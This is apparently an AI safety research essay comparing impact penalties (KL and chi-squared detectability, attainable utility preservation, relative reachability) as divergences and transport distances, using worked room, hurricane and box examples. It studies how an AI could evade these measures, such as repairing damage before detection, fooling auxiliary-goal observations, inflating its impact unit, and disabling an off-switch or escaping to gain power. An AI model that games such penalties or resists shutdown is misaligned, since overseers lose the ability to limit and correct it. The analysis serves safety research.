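The ratio in this definition is the likelihood ratio, the standard quantity for testing between two hypotheses, and KL is the expected value of its logarithm. Suppose an observer checks each night where the delivery robot has parked. The robot chooses bay A with probability 0.5 if the AI is off and 0.9 if the AI is on, independently each night. If the AI is on, each night adds an average of 0.37 nats to the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 corresponds to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which the expected total passes on the seventh night. If the AI raises the probability only to 0.6, each night adds an average of 0.02 nats, and the expected total takes 115 nights to pass 2.3. The number of nights needed is inversely proportional to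 the KL divergence per night.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula averages the ratio itself, which ties it to the chi-squared divergence instead. If the AI is on, the average ratio of an outcome's probability with the AI on to its baseline probability is 1 plus this divergence. For the first robot, that average is 1.64 per night. The averages multiply over independent nights, and their product passes 10 on the fifth night. For the weaker effect, this takes 59 nights.

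Averaging the ratio gives rare events great influence. Suppose some future has a probability of one in a thousand with the AI on and one in ten million with it off. That future adds 10 to the expected ratio, which is enough on its own to pass the threshold, but it adds only 0.009 nats to the KL divergence. Arbital recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, reacted with wordless alarm to a proposed penalty whose denominator could come close to zero. An agent with that penalty would devote all its effort to reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties.

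Taking logarithms converts a requirement of undetectability directly into a limit on KL divergence. For the AI to stay below the threshold even if the observer sees the full record, the KL divergence between the two distributions over that record can be at most 2.3 nats. If the observer is allowed to reach the threshold with 1% of the data, the limit is about 230 nats, assuming the pieces of data are independent and equally informative. A penalty weight doesn't convert as directly, because ρ is inversely proportional to the KL divergence, so a fixed λ on 1 − ρ doesn't subtract a fixed amount of reward per nat.

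Detectability is also a poor measure of damage. A broken vase that somebody sweeps up and forgets may leave no trace after 50 years. A commenter on Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI no back channels* (2013) pointed out that a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. In the 2012 discussion, Armstrong had guarded against this by penalizing the largest deviation at any moment, so a later repair cannot cancel the penalty for an earlier seizure of power.

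For the three penalties, the four questions have these answers:

| Penalty | What it compares | When it is zero away from the baseline | Does it depend on what the worlds are? | Unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a cell | Probabilities of groups of worlds | The AI changes only things that no variable records | Only through the grouping | Reward |
| Largest change in expected utility | Expected utilities, given various facts | No listed utility function gains or loses on average | Yes, through the utility functions | Reward per unit of utility |
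| Detectability, as 1 − ρ | Probabilities of later evidence | Only the full record gives the AI away | Only through the traces they leave | Reward, for going from undetectable to obvious |

### When every action has the maximum impact

A simpler penalty would count how many variables the AI affects. Arbital objects that every act affects every later event at least slightly, since even twitching a thumb changes its gravitational pull on distant atoms. Every action then gets the same maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which action the AI chooses. An AI with a crude model of the world might see few connections between its actions and distant events, and so act cautiously throughout its training, but the penalty would stop having any effect once the AI learned more physics.

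Arbital then considers penalizing the expected distance between what happens and what would have happened with the AI off. Chaotic systems can push this penalty to its maximum too. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten coasts, each equally likely whether the AI is on or off, but any action by the AI, however small, picks the coast anew at random. The hurricane then has a 0.9 probability of striking a different coast than it would have with the AI off. If any difference counts as a distance of 1, the expected distance is 0.9 whatever the AI does, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to avoid steering the hurricane to a particular coast.

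The two distributions over coasts, however, are identical, so every divergence and every transport distance between them is zero. In his 2012 post, Armstrong insists that the AI estimate the two probabilities first and then take the difference. If the AI steers the hurricane to a chosen coast, that coast's probability rises from 0.1 to 1 and the penalty rises too. This is a good reason to define impact as a distance between distributions, since comparing pairs of outcomes counts chaotic differences as impact.

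It also makes impact depend on what the AI can foresee. Arbital asks whether the AI may then release poisons as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. The answer depends on which variables the penalty covers. If a poison kills one random person in a million, each person's risk of death rises by one in a million, so a penalty calculated separately for each person would barely increase. But the probability that somebody dies of the poison rises to 1, and a penalty that includes the number of deaths would fully reflect that change.

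In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky objected that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and hold the variables to their original course. One reply was that the AI can always do nothing and incur no penalty. If its reward is at most 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1, so the designers only need a grouping under which massive nanotechnology reliably incurs a penalty above 1. Armstrong wanted variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances and predictably to large ones, so that the AI could not foresee its minor effects on them but a takeover would still change them predictably. He worried mainly that there might not be enough such variables to cover every kind of misbehaviour.

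These replies make a stronger case that the AI would be safe than that it would be useful. Another commenter imagined asking an AI whether a certain computer program ever halts, when the AI can foresee that the true answer would lead to a new energy technology. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that news of the AI having done anything at all might affect economic policy and the future of AI development. If it did, every value of λ would either keep the AI idle or allow it to be dangerous.

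### Choosing what counts

The variables were meant to spare designers from having to specify human values. The rotation of Io, for example, can serve as an alarm even if nobody cares much about it. But someone still has to decide which differences between worlds to ignore, and in the room example that decision determines which route the agent takes. If the only variable is whether the vase is intact, the pebble route has a penalty of 0 and the vase route a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the pebble route for any λ above 0.1.

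The same grouping lets KL distinguish the two routes. Under the smoothed baseline policy, the vase stays intact with probability 0.99, so the KL divergence is 0.01 nats for always taking the pebble route and 4.6 nats for always taking the vase route. An f-divergence can therefore treat vases and pebbles differently, provided the designer has already decided that pebbles don't matter.

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an AI that paints every car pink. It is fine for people to notice the paint, but not for machines in the paint to keep replicating. Both are further consequences of finishing the task, so a rule that exempts the first must not exempt the second.

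Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the intended result from the penalty by conditioning on it. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners announce a success if that stock beats all the others. A random choice would succeed with probability 1/1000. With conditioning, the penalty compares worlds with the AI on to worlds with the AI off, given that a success is announced in both. Making a one-in-a-thousand event certain adds ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats to a KL penalty. Conditioning on the event removes exactly that amount and leaves the penalty for everything else the AI changes.

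In 2019, the LessWrong user Gurkenglas proposed measuring an AI's impact on plans. The designers start with a distribution over plans that people might use without an AI, such as rules for trading stocks. The AI produces a new distribution, and the AI's impact is the largest factor by which it makes any plan more likely. A factor of two counts as one bit. Gurkenglas argued that one bit would be plenty to get rich, since the AI could discard the unprofitable half of the trading rules.

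This penalty is already a divergence, and its limit caps that divergence. If no plan becomes more than twice as likely, the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the total probability of harmful plans at most doubles, whichever plans those are. How useful this guarantee is depends on the original distribution. In the room, the smoothed baseline policy does nothing 98% of the time, so a one-bit limit, which lets probabilities at most double, caps each route's probability at 0.02. The agent would almost never break the vase, but its expected reward could not exceed 0.038.

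## Attainable utility preservation as a transport distance from doing nothing

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) applies the idea behind Armstrong and Levinstein's second penalty to single actions. The agent compares each action with a no-op in the same state, so the baseline is stepwise inaction.

Turner and colleagues write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function as well as possible. The penalty for the action is

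Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the no-op. Dividing by the number of functions turns the sum into an average, which only changes the scale of λ. In the room with the vase, the average is (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02 for the pebble route and (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 for the vase route, so breaking the vase incurs twenty times the penalty of shifting the pebble.

The penalty counts gains in attainable utility as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. If an agent expects people to switch it off unless it acts, hiding from them would leave it with higher attainable utilities than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

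### From attainable utilities to distributions

The distributions needed to write AUP as a divergence are already inside the attainable utilities. Suppose the auxiliary functions reward states, and let Vᵢ(s′) be the attainable utility from state s′ onwards. An agent that takes action a in state s collects the reward for being in s and then moves to a random next state:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) + γ · E[Vᵢ(s′) after a]

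The formula for the no-op begins with the same Rᵢ(s), which cancels when we subtract:

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = γ · |E[Vᵢ(s′) after a] − E[Vᵢ(s′) after ∅]|

So each term of the penalty is γ times the difference in expected attainable utility between two next-state distributions.

The average of these terms is an integral probability metric, which is defined as the largest difference in expected value over a set of test functions. The average fits this definition because each absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so the sum is the largest total we can get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. With two auxiliary functions, the test functions are ½(V₁ + V₂), ½(V₁ − V₂) and their negatives. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that such a metric can be an f-divergence only if it is a multiple of total variation. In the room, both routes lead to a state that doing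 nothing never produces, so both have a total variation of 1 from the no-op. Their penalties are 0.02 and 0.4, so the penalty is not a multiple of total variation and therefore not an f-divergence.

AUP handles chaos well because the agent takes expected values before it subtracts. In the hurricane example, the agent's mere activity doesn't change the distribution over coasts, so it doesn't change any expected attainable utility either. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities instead of single trajectories for this reason, and in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did so. The derivation above suggests that AUP with exact Q-values already does this for the next state, although it reduces each distribution to a list of averages.

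A penalty that compares expected values can be zero even when an action adds risk. Suppose a no-op leaves one vase intact, while some action leaves either two or none, with equal probability. If the only auxiliary function rewards the number of intact vases, its expected value is 1 in both cases, so the penalty is zero. Adding a function that rewards having exactly one intact vase would make the penalty nonzero.

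### Choosing the auxiliary functions at random

A transport distance needs costs, and AUP can generate them from reward functions that nobody has to design. Turner and colleagues drew each function at random in their experiments, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1.

Now imagine averaging over a whole continuous distribution of reward functions instead of a finite sample. The result is the attainable utility distance between two state distributions:

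d(P, Q) = average over R of |E_P[V_R] − E_Q[V_R]|

This is a metric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality because absolute differences do. It is also zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. Under any fixed policy, the expected reward is a sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of visits to that state. The policy and the weights determine the starting distribution, so if P and Q differ, their weights differ too. The two sums can then be equal only if the rewards satisfy an exact linear equation, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. In a finite problem, it is enough to check the deterministic policies, since there are finitely many.

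The average of the absolute changes is also at least as large as the change in the average. So if an action makes the agent better at pursuing goals in general, its distance from the no-op is at least as large as the average gain.

With n functions drawn at random, the AUP penalty is a sampled estimate of γ times this distance. To see how good an estimate it is, multiply all attainable utilities by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, then gives

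P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Turner and colleagues used 30 functions by default. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 60) ≈ 0.25, so with 95% confidence the estimate is within 0.25 of the true distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an error of at most 0.1 at the same confidence, the bound requires 185 functions for one action in one state, or about 530 for a thousand state-action pairs at once.

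The agents performed better than these weak guarantees suggest. One of Turner and colleagues' test worlds is a small grid where the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. Five random functions were enough for the agent to reach the goal without trapping the crate, even though the bound for five functions allows an error of 0.61. To choose a path, the agent only needs the penalty to be clearly larger for trapping the crate than for an ordinary step, which takes much less precision than measuring the distance. Turner and colleagues infer that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, one would expect to need an enormous number of random functions to find one that resembles "don't have side effects".

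### What a finite set must miss

If there are fewer than |S| − 1 auxiliary functions, where |S| is the number of states, the penalty is zero for some pairs of different distributions. The difference between two distributions is a list of |S| numbers that sum to zero, so |S| − 1 of them can vary freely. The penalty is zero when this list satisfies one linear equation for each auxiliary function. With fewer than |S| − 1 equations, some nonzero list that sums to zero satisfies them all, and it can be scaled down to be the difference between two distributions.

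The room has three possible next states, so the designer needs at least two functions, and the two in the table are enough. If the designer keeps only the first, shifting the pebble has a penalty of zero. If the designer keeps only the second, breaking the vase has a penalty of zero, and the agent breaks it at every value of λ.

This does not contradict the proof that the attainable utility distance is a metric. The proof shows that, for any two distributions chosen beforehand, a single random function almost certainly distinguishes them. But once the functions are fixed, there are pairs of distributions that they fail to distinguish. An agent that searches for high reward at low penalty has a reason to find such a pair, if its actions can produce one.

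*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 blog post that introduced an earlier version of AUP, describes a more deliberate way to escape the penalty. In that version, the auxiliary goals are functions of what the agent observes. The agent could build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it observations that score well on that goal. It could then keep every auxiliary attainable utility at its no-op level while changing the world as much as its main goal required. The post proposes also penalizing any action that doesn't help with the main goal, which it describes as a likely remedy but doesn't prove would work.

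### Reversible changes are cheap

With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. An irreversible change can therefore alter an attainable utility by as much as 250. A change that the agent can undo in one step alters it by at most 1. From the changed state, the agent can spend one step returning and then carry on as before, so

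V(changed) ≥ γ · V(original)

and the loss is at most (1 − γ) · V(original) ≤ 1. The same argument in the other direction limits the gain to 1. An ordinary step on a grid is thus at most 0.4% as far from the no-op as the largest irreversible change. When γ is 0.9, the corresponding figure is 10%. This fits the experiments, in which a low γ penalized movement heavily and the best results in the crate world came at about 0.996.

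The costs that random functions generate therefore depend mainly on reversibility. Suppose the pebble falls down a well, and neither the pebble nor a broken vase can be recovered. If the two accidents make matching sets of future states unreachable, and the reward distribution treats all states alike, then swapping the labels "vase" and "pebble" changes nothing, so both accidents have the same attainable utility distance from the no-op. The room's penalties differ by a factor of twenty because its auxiliary functions treat the vase and the pebble differently. A designer who wants a lost vase to count for more than a lost pebble still has to put that preference into the auxiliary functions.

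The penalty can be higher for a harmless act than for a harmful one if the harmless act closes off more of the agent's options. In an example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent can spill a bucket of paint or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The four auxiliary goals are having spilled paint, having no spilled paint, being in the closet and being outside it. Spilling the paint rules out only having no spilled paint, for an average penalty of 0.25. Entering the closet rules out both being outside and having spilled paint, for an average penalty of 0.5.

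Reversibility also depends on the agent. If a robot can restore a broken vase perfectly in one step, breaking it incurs no more penalty than an ordinary step, even if the vase's owner would object. The 2018 post considers an agent with perfect control over every particle. That agent can reverse anything it does, so the penalty needs a special rule to restrain it.

### Moving all the probability to the no-op

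So far, each comparison has been between the consequences of two actions. To compare probabilities of actions instead, as the KL penalty for language models does, let c(a, b) be the average absolute difference in attainable utility between any two actions:

c(a, b) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)|

The AUP penalty for action a is c(a, ∅). If the agent follows policy π, its expected penalty in state s is Σ π(a|s) · c(a, ∅).

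Now take a baseline policy that always does nothing, and find the transport distance from π to it, with c as the cost of moving probability from one action to another. All the probability has to end up on the no-op, so there is only one way to move it. Moving the probability π(a|s) from action a costs π(a|s) · c(a, ∅), so the transport distance is

W(π, always ∅) = Σ π(a|s) · c(a, ∅)

This is exactly the expected AUP penalty, so AUP fits the divergence template E[r] − β · D(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ always takes the no-op, D is a transport distance whose costs depend on the state, and λ takes the place of β. Summing over the states the agent visits gives the total penalty for an episode, as it does for KL.

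The values for several policies in the room are:

| Policy | Expected AUP penalty, or transport distance | Total variation from always doing nothing | KL from always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pebble route half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.01 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| Vase route half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| Always take the pebble route | 0.02 | 1 | Infinite |
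| Always take the vase route | 0.4 | 1 | Infinite |

If both routes had the same penalty k, the expected AUP penalty would be k times the probability of doing anything other than the no-op. That probability is the total variation distance from always doing nothing. With unequal penalties, total variation only bounds the expected penalty, which in the room lies between 0.02 and 0.4 times the total variation.

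The baseline gives both routes a probability of zero, so any f-divergence from it depends only on how often the agent does nothing, not on which route it takes. Swapping the two distributions makes KL finite, but its value, −ln π(∅|s), still doesn't depend on the route. So AUP's expected penalty is an exact transport distance from inaction, but it can't be an f-divergence from inaction unless all actions other than doing nothing have the same penalty.

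The transport form also removes the need for a smoothed baseline. Always taking the pebble route has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the room's smoothed policy, which takes each route with probability 0.01. If the designer lowers that probability to 0.001, the divergence rises to 6.9 nats, although the room is unchanged. The transport distance between always taking the pebble route and the smoothed policy is 0.0238 with the first smoothing and 0.0204 with the second, close to the 0.02 without smoothing.

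### How much the rewriting adds

The equation by itself doesn't single out AUP. Any penalty on actions that is never negative and is zero for the no-op equals a transport distance from the no-op, if we define the transport cost from the no-op to each action as that action's penalty. This includes penalties that count only losses, such as the average loss in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

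AUP's function c gives a cost between every pair of actions, not just between each action and the no-op. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It fails to be a metric only because two different actions can have the same attainable utilities, which makes the cost between them zero. In the room, the cost between the pebble route and the vase route is (0.8 + 0.04)/2 = 0.42.

These extra costs let a designer replace the no-op with another baseline policy, which matters for an agent driving on a highway. Suppose a safe driver would use either of two lanes with equal probability, and the agent does the same. One way to extend AUP would be to compare each action of the agent with an independent random action of the safe driver. Half the time the two would be in different lanes, so the agent would be penalized even though it imitates the baseline perfectly. The transport distance avoids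 this penalty because it is zero when the two policies are identical.

This rewriting of AUP seems to be unpublished, but similar penalties exist in other fields. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) uses a penalty of λ times the transport distance between a person's policy and a prior, the behaviour the person would fall back on. The penalty is meant to model people who reason imperfectly and stick to habits, not to limit side effects.

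Their data come from a game in which players choose how many of their 40 tokens to put into a common pool. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing, and one of the priors puts all its probability on that choice. The distance between two choices is the difference in tokens. By the same reasoning as for the no-op, the transport distance from this prior is the expected contribution. For example, a player who gives 10 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise is at a distance of 5. KL is infinite for such a player. When Evans and colleagues gave every choice a small probability to keep KL finite, it still grew very rapidly in the early rounds. For actions with no natural order, they suggest using the same distance between every pair of different actions, which again gives a multiple of total variation.

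Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, survey another use, in which a learning algorithm limits the transport distance between an agent's new policy and a baseline, the policy from the last round of training. A robot arm that moves slightly differently then counts as less changed than one that moves in the opposite direction, even if the probabilities have changed equally. The transport cost usually measures how physically different the actions are. Zhu and colleagues stress that the method depends heavily on the choice of this cost, which the auxiliary functions determine in AUP.

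### Looking only one step ahead

The cost c can be far too small for a slow-acting change. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that people will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it takes one no-op, its attainable utility is 249, because an agent that pursued the auxiliary function would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or is shut down.

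To fix this, they let the agent use a model of the world to compare two longer futures. In one it takes the action and then does nothing until step nine, and in the other it does nothing throughout. By step nine it is too late to disable the off-switch, so the comparison includes the full difference. The version of AUP with this lookahead got the best outcome in all five of their test worlds, while a version without a model disabled the off-switch. The planning agents had perfect models of very small worlds, so these results provide little evidence about an agent that has to learn its model.

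The transport rewriting still holds with the longer comparison. Only the costs change, because they now depend on the attainable utilities several steps later.

### The units of λ

Without any normalization, λ is in reward per unit of attainable utility. That unit is as arbitrary as the scale of Armstrong and Levinstein's utility functions. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the summed penalty by the total attainable utility after a no-op, which they call SCALE:

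r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In the room, SCALE is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the scaled penalties are 0.04/1.3 ≈ 0.03 and 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62. These ratios have no units, so λ is in units of reward. Turner and colleagues also prove that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

Multiplying all the auxiliary functions by ten multiplies both sums by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to all of them changes the ratio. If every attainable utility in the room were higher by 1, SCALE would be 3.3 and the scaled penalty for the vase route would fall from 0.62 to 0.24, even though the route would change each attainable utility by as much as before. The designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty of a mild action instead, because added constants cancel from both penalties. With the pebble route as the mild action,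 the scaled penalty is 1 for the pebble route and 20 for the vase route.

Neither method helps if the functions are rescaled separately. Multiplying only the second auxiliary function by 20 raises the pebble's summed penalty from 0.04 to 0.8, the same as the vase's.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the mild action is operating a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the penalty for this action is the ImpactUnit. The designer picks a number N, and the agent divides its total penalty by N times the ImpactUnit before subtracting it from a utility between 0 and 1. Doing nothing has no penalty, so the agent never chooses a plan with an expected scaled penalty above 1, which limits its planned impact to N ImpactUnits. If shifting the pebble were the unit and N were 5, the agent could shift up to five pebbles but could not break the vase, which would use 20 units.

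This argument converts any weight λ into a transport budget. If the total task reward is at most 1 and doing nothing earns at least 0, an agent that maximizes reward minus λ times the distance will never choose a route with a distance above 1/λ, because doing nothing would score higher. For λ = 5, the limit is 0.2, which allows the pebble route (0.02) and excludes the vase route (0.4). This is only an upper bound, since the agent may give up a high-impact route at a much lower weight if a gentler one earns almost as much reward. A direct budget of 0.2 is also more permissive than a weight of 5, because it would let the agent break the vase half the time.

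Because the unit is based on the penalty of a real action, an agent could try to enlarge its allowance by making paperclip production more disruptive. The 2018 post therefore assigns a prohibitive penalty to any action that the agent expects to have this effect. If the ImpactUnit ever falls to zero, the same penalty applies to every action except the no-op. The post also recommends starting with a small N and raising it slowly, but acknowledges that nobody knows which new plans a larger N allows until they try it.

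The length of a time step affects the unit too. By the triangle inequality, splitting one action into several smaller ones can raise the total penalty but never lower it. An agent therefore can't avoid the penalty for a large change by making it in many small steps, but the same λ can be stricter for a robot that makes ten decisions a second than for one that makes one.

With SCALE, λ = 1 was a sharp threshold in the test worlds, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so every attainable utility falls to zero. The summed penalty then equals SCALE, so the ratio is 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, whichever random functions Turner and colleagues drew. Their default λ of 0.67 leaves a reward of 0.33.

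This threshold comes from how the episodes end, so it doesn't indicate how much damage a weight of 1 permits. A scaled penalty of 1 is also the most an agent can incur by losing options, since attainable utilities can't fall below zero when rewards are never negative. The penalty for gaining options has no such limit. If an agent would be nearly powerless after a no-op but could escape to a position with ten times the attainable utility for every goal, its scaled penalty for escaping would be 9.

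## Relative reachability, which penalizes only losses

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced before AUP, measures an agent's options by which states it can still reach. It penalizes the agent only for losing options, whereas AUP also penalizes the agent for gaining them.

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.35. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0, and every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

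Krakovna and colleagues compare two deviation measures built from this quantity. Write s for the actual state, s′ for the baseline state and |S| for the number of states:

- unreachability: 1 − R(s; s′)
- relative reachability: (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Unreachability measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each state, and ignores states that have become easier to reach.

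For an example, let the agent in the room take more than one step. In one step it can shift the pebble, put the pebble back, or break the vase, but it can never mend the vase. The room then has four states. With γᵣ = 0.9 and a baseline in which nothing has changed, the values are:

| Actual state | Reachability of "nothing changed" | Of "pebble shifted" | Of "vase broken" | Of "both" | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
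|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Pebble shifted | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0475 |
| Vase broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.475 |

Shifting the pebble puts the two states with the pebble in place one step further away. The losses are 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty is their sum divided by four, or 0.0475. Breaking the vase causes losses of 1 and 0.9, so its penalty is ten times as large.

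### One formula for both penalties

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of a value-difference measure:

Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

For relative reachability, x runs over states, Vₓ is the reachability of x, each weight wₓ is 1/|S|, and f keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero. For attainable utility, x runs over auxiliary reward functions, Vₓ is the attainable utility, and f is the absolute value. The designer can choose f independently of the other terms, so relative reachability could also penalize gains, and AUP could ignore them.

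If an auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches a particular state, and nothing otherwise, its attainable utility equals that state's reachability. Relative reachability needs one such function for every state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the exact version infeasible beyond small gridworlds, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

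### Testing it as a divergence

In the sum for relative reachability, the term for the baseline state itself is 1 − R(s; s′), which is the unreachability. Relative reachability is therefore at least 1/|S| times unreachability. It is also never more than unreachability, because the agent can get to any state x by first returning to the baseline:

R(s; x) ≥ R(s; s′) · R(s′; x)

So both measures are zero at the same states, those where R(s; s′) = 1. Without discounting, these include every state from which the agent is certain to be able to return to the baseline, so the baseline is one of many states with no penalty. Shifting the pebble, for example, incurs no penalty. With discounting, each step needed to return lowers R(s; s′), so only the baseline has a penalty of zero.

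Relative reachability is not symmetric. If the vase is intact in the baseline and the agent breaks it, the penalty is 0.475. If the vase breaks in the baseline and the agent's action leaves it intact, the penalty is 0.0475, because the states with a broken vase are now a step further away. The triangle inequality does hold. For any three numbers,

max(a − c, 0) ≤ max(a − b, 0) + max(b − c, 0)

and averaging this over all states, with a, b and c as the reachabilities from three different states, gives the inequality for the whole measure.

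In the loosest statistical sense, a divergence is any measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when the things compared are identical. Discounted relative reachability meets this definition, but the undiscounted version doesn't. Neither version is an f-divergence between distributions over the agent's present state, because an f-divergence has the same value for every pair of different certain outcomes, and the table has both 0.0475 and 0.475.

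Its asymmetry also means that relative reachability is not an integral probability metric, though it is close to one. Each group of states defines a test function, which is the sum of their reachabilities divided by |S|. Relative reachability is the largest fall in any of these functions, because the fall is largest for the group containing exactly the states that have become harder to reach. An integral probability metric would also include the negative of every test function, so gains would count too.

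Domingo-Enrich, Schiff and Mroueh (*Learning with Stochastic Orders*, 2022) study a similar one-sided measure that uses convex functions as its test functions. It is zero exactly when the first distribution dominates the second, meaning roughly that the first is the same as the second or more spread out. They use it to train image generators to produce output at least as varied as a baseline model's, with no penalty for more variety. They prove that adding the measure in both directions gives a true distance. For relative reachability in the room, this sum is 0.475 + 0.0475 = 0.5225, which is the penalty that counts gains and losses alike.

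A transport distance can express the relative reachability penalty if the cost of moving probability is allowed to depend on the direction, which is a small change to its definition. The expected penalty relative to a fixed baseline state is then the cost of moving all the probability between that state and the agent's distribution.

### Saturation in the Box environment

Krakovna and colleagues also tested their penalties in Turner and colleagues' crate world, which they call Box. The agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The shortest path traps the box in a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. But the agent has to stand on the other side of the box to move it back, so it can't return to the exact starting state after taking either path.

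Unreachability therefore gives both paths the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. On a scale where 0 means the agent took the unsafe path and 1 the safe path, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline Krakovna and colleagues tried, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. A constant penalty may even make the problem worse. *IncentRL* (2026) notes that incurring one until an episode ends can favour ending the episode sooner.

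Total variation also saturates at 1, whether the box is in the corner or one square to the right. Undiscounted unreachability in a deterministic world is itself a total variation. Suppose we group the states into two cells, the first containing every state from which the agent can return to the baseline and the second containing the rest. The baseline state is certain to be in the first cell, so the total variation is the probability that the agent ends up in the second, which is its expected unreachability. This penalty is therefore an f-divergence on a grouping of states, and it fails in Box because the grouping is too coarse.

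Relative reachability can also be written as a total variation if the distributions are over the states the agent could reach instead of its current state. In a deterministic world without discounting, as before, let B be the set of states reachable from the baseline state and A the set reachable from the actual state. Relative reachability is the number of states in B but not in A, divided by |S|.

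Suppose we draw one state uniformly from B and another uniformly from A. If A is no larger than B, every state in A is at least as likely in the second draw as in the first, so the only states that become less likely are those in B but not in A. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the sum of these decreases in probability, which equals the share of B that the agent has lost. Multiplying it by |B|/|S| gives relative reachability.

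Suppose a simplified box world has ten states, all reachable from the start. Eight remain reachable after the push to the right and two after the push into the corner. Relative reachability and total variation are both 0.2 for the push to the right and 0.8 for the push into the corner, while unreachability is 1 for either push. Total variation no longer saturates because the sets of reachable states overlap.

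The KL divergence of the draw from A relative to the draw from B is finite whenever A lies inside B, which is always the case when the baseline is the starting state. It then equals ln(|B|/|A|), which is 0.22 nats for the push to the right and 1.61 nats for the corner. A rule that the agent may never lose more than a fifth of its options is therefore the same as limiting the KL divergence to 0.22 nats in every state. A fixed weight on the relative reachability penalty can't be converted into a fixed weight on the KL divergence, because the divergence is the negative logarithm of the share of options that remains, while relative reachability is proportional to the share lost.

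*IncentRL* writes an agent's distance from its goal as a KL divergence between two-outcome distributions, and notes that this doesn't make it better than a plain distance penalty. Similarly, the KL form of relative reachability ranks the two pushes the same way as the original penalty. It does convert lost options into nats, but those nats concern what the agent could do later, so a KL budget on its action probabilities would not enforce the penalty.

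### What counts as a state

The share of options lost depends on how the designer describes the world. If, in the earlier example, the designer records only whether the vase is intact and whether the pebble is in the well, there are four states, and either accident makes half of them unreachable. If the designer also records which of 99 spots the pebble occupies when it is not in the well, there are 200 states. Breaking the vase still makes half of them, or 100, unreachable, but dropping the pebble down the well makes 198 unreachable, so its penalty is almost twice as large.

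On AXRP, Krakovna said the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about. She hoped an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself. The designer can also make the vase count for more by giving each state its own weight. This works in the total variation form too, where the designer draws states in proportion to their weights.

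### A weight from 0.1 to 300

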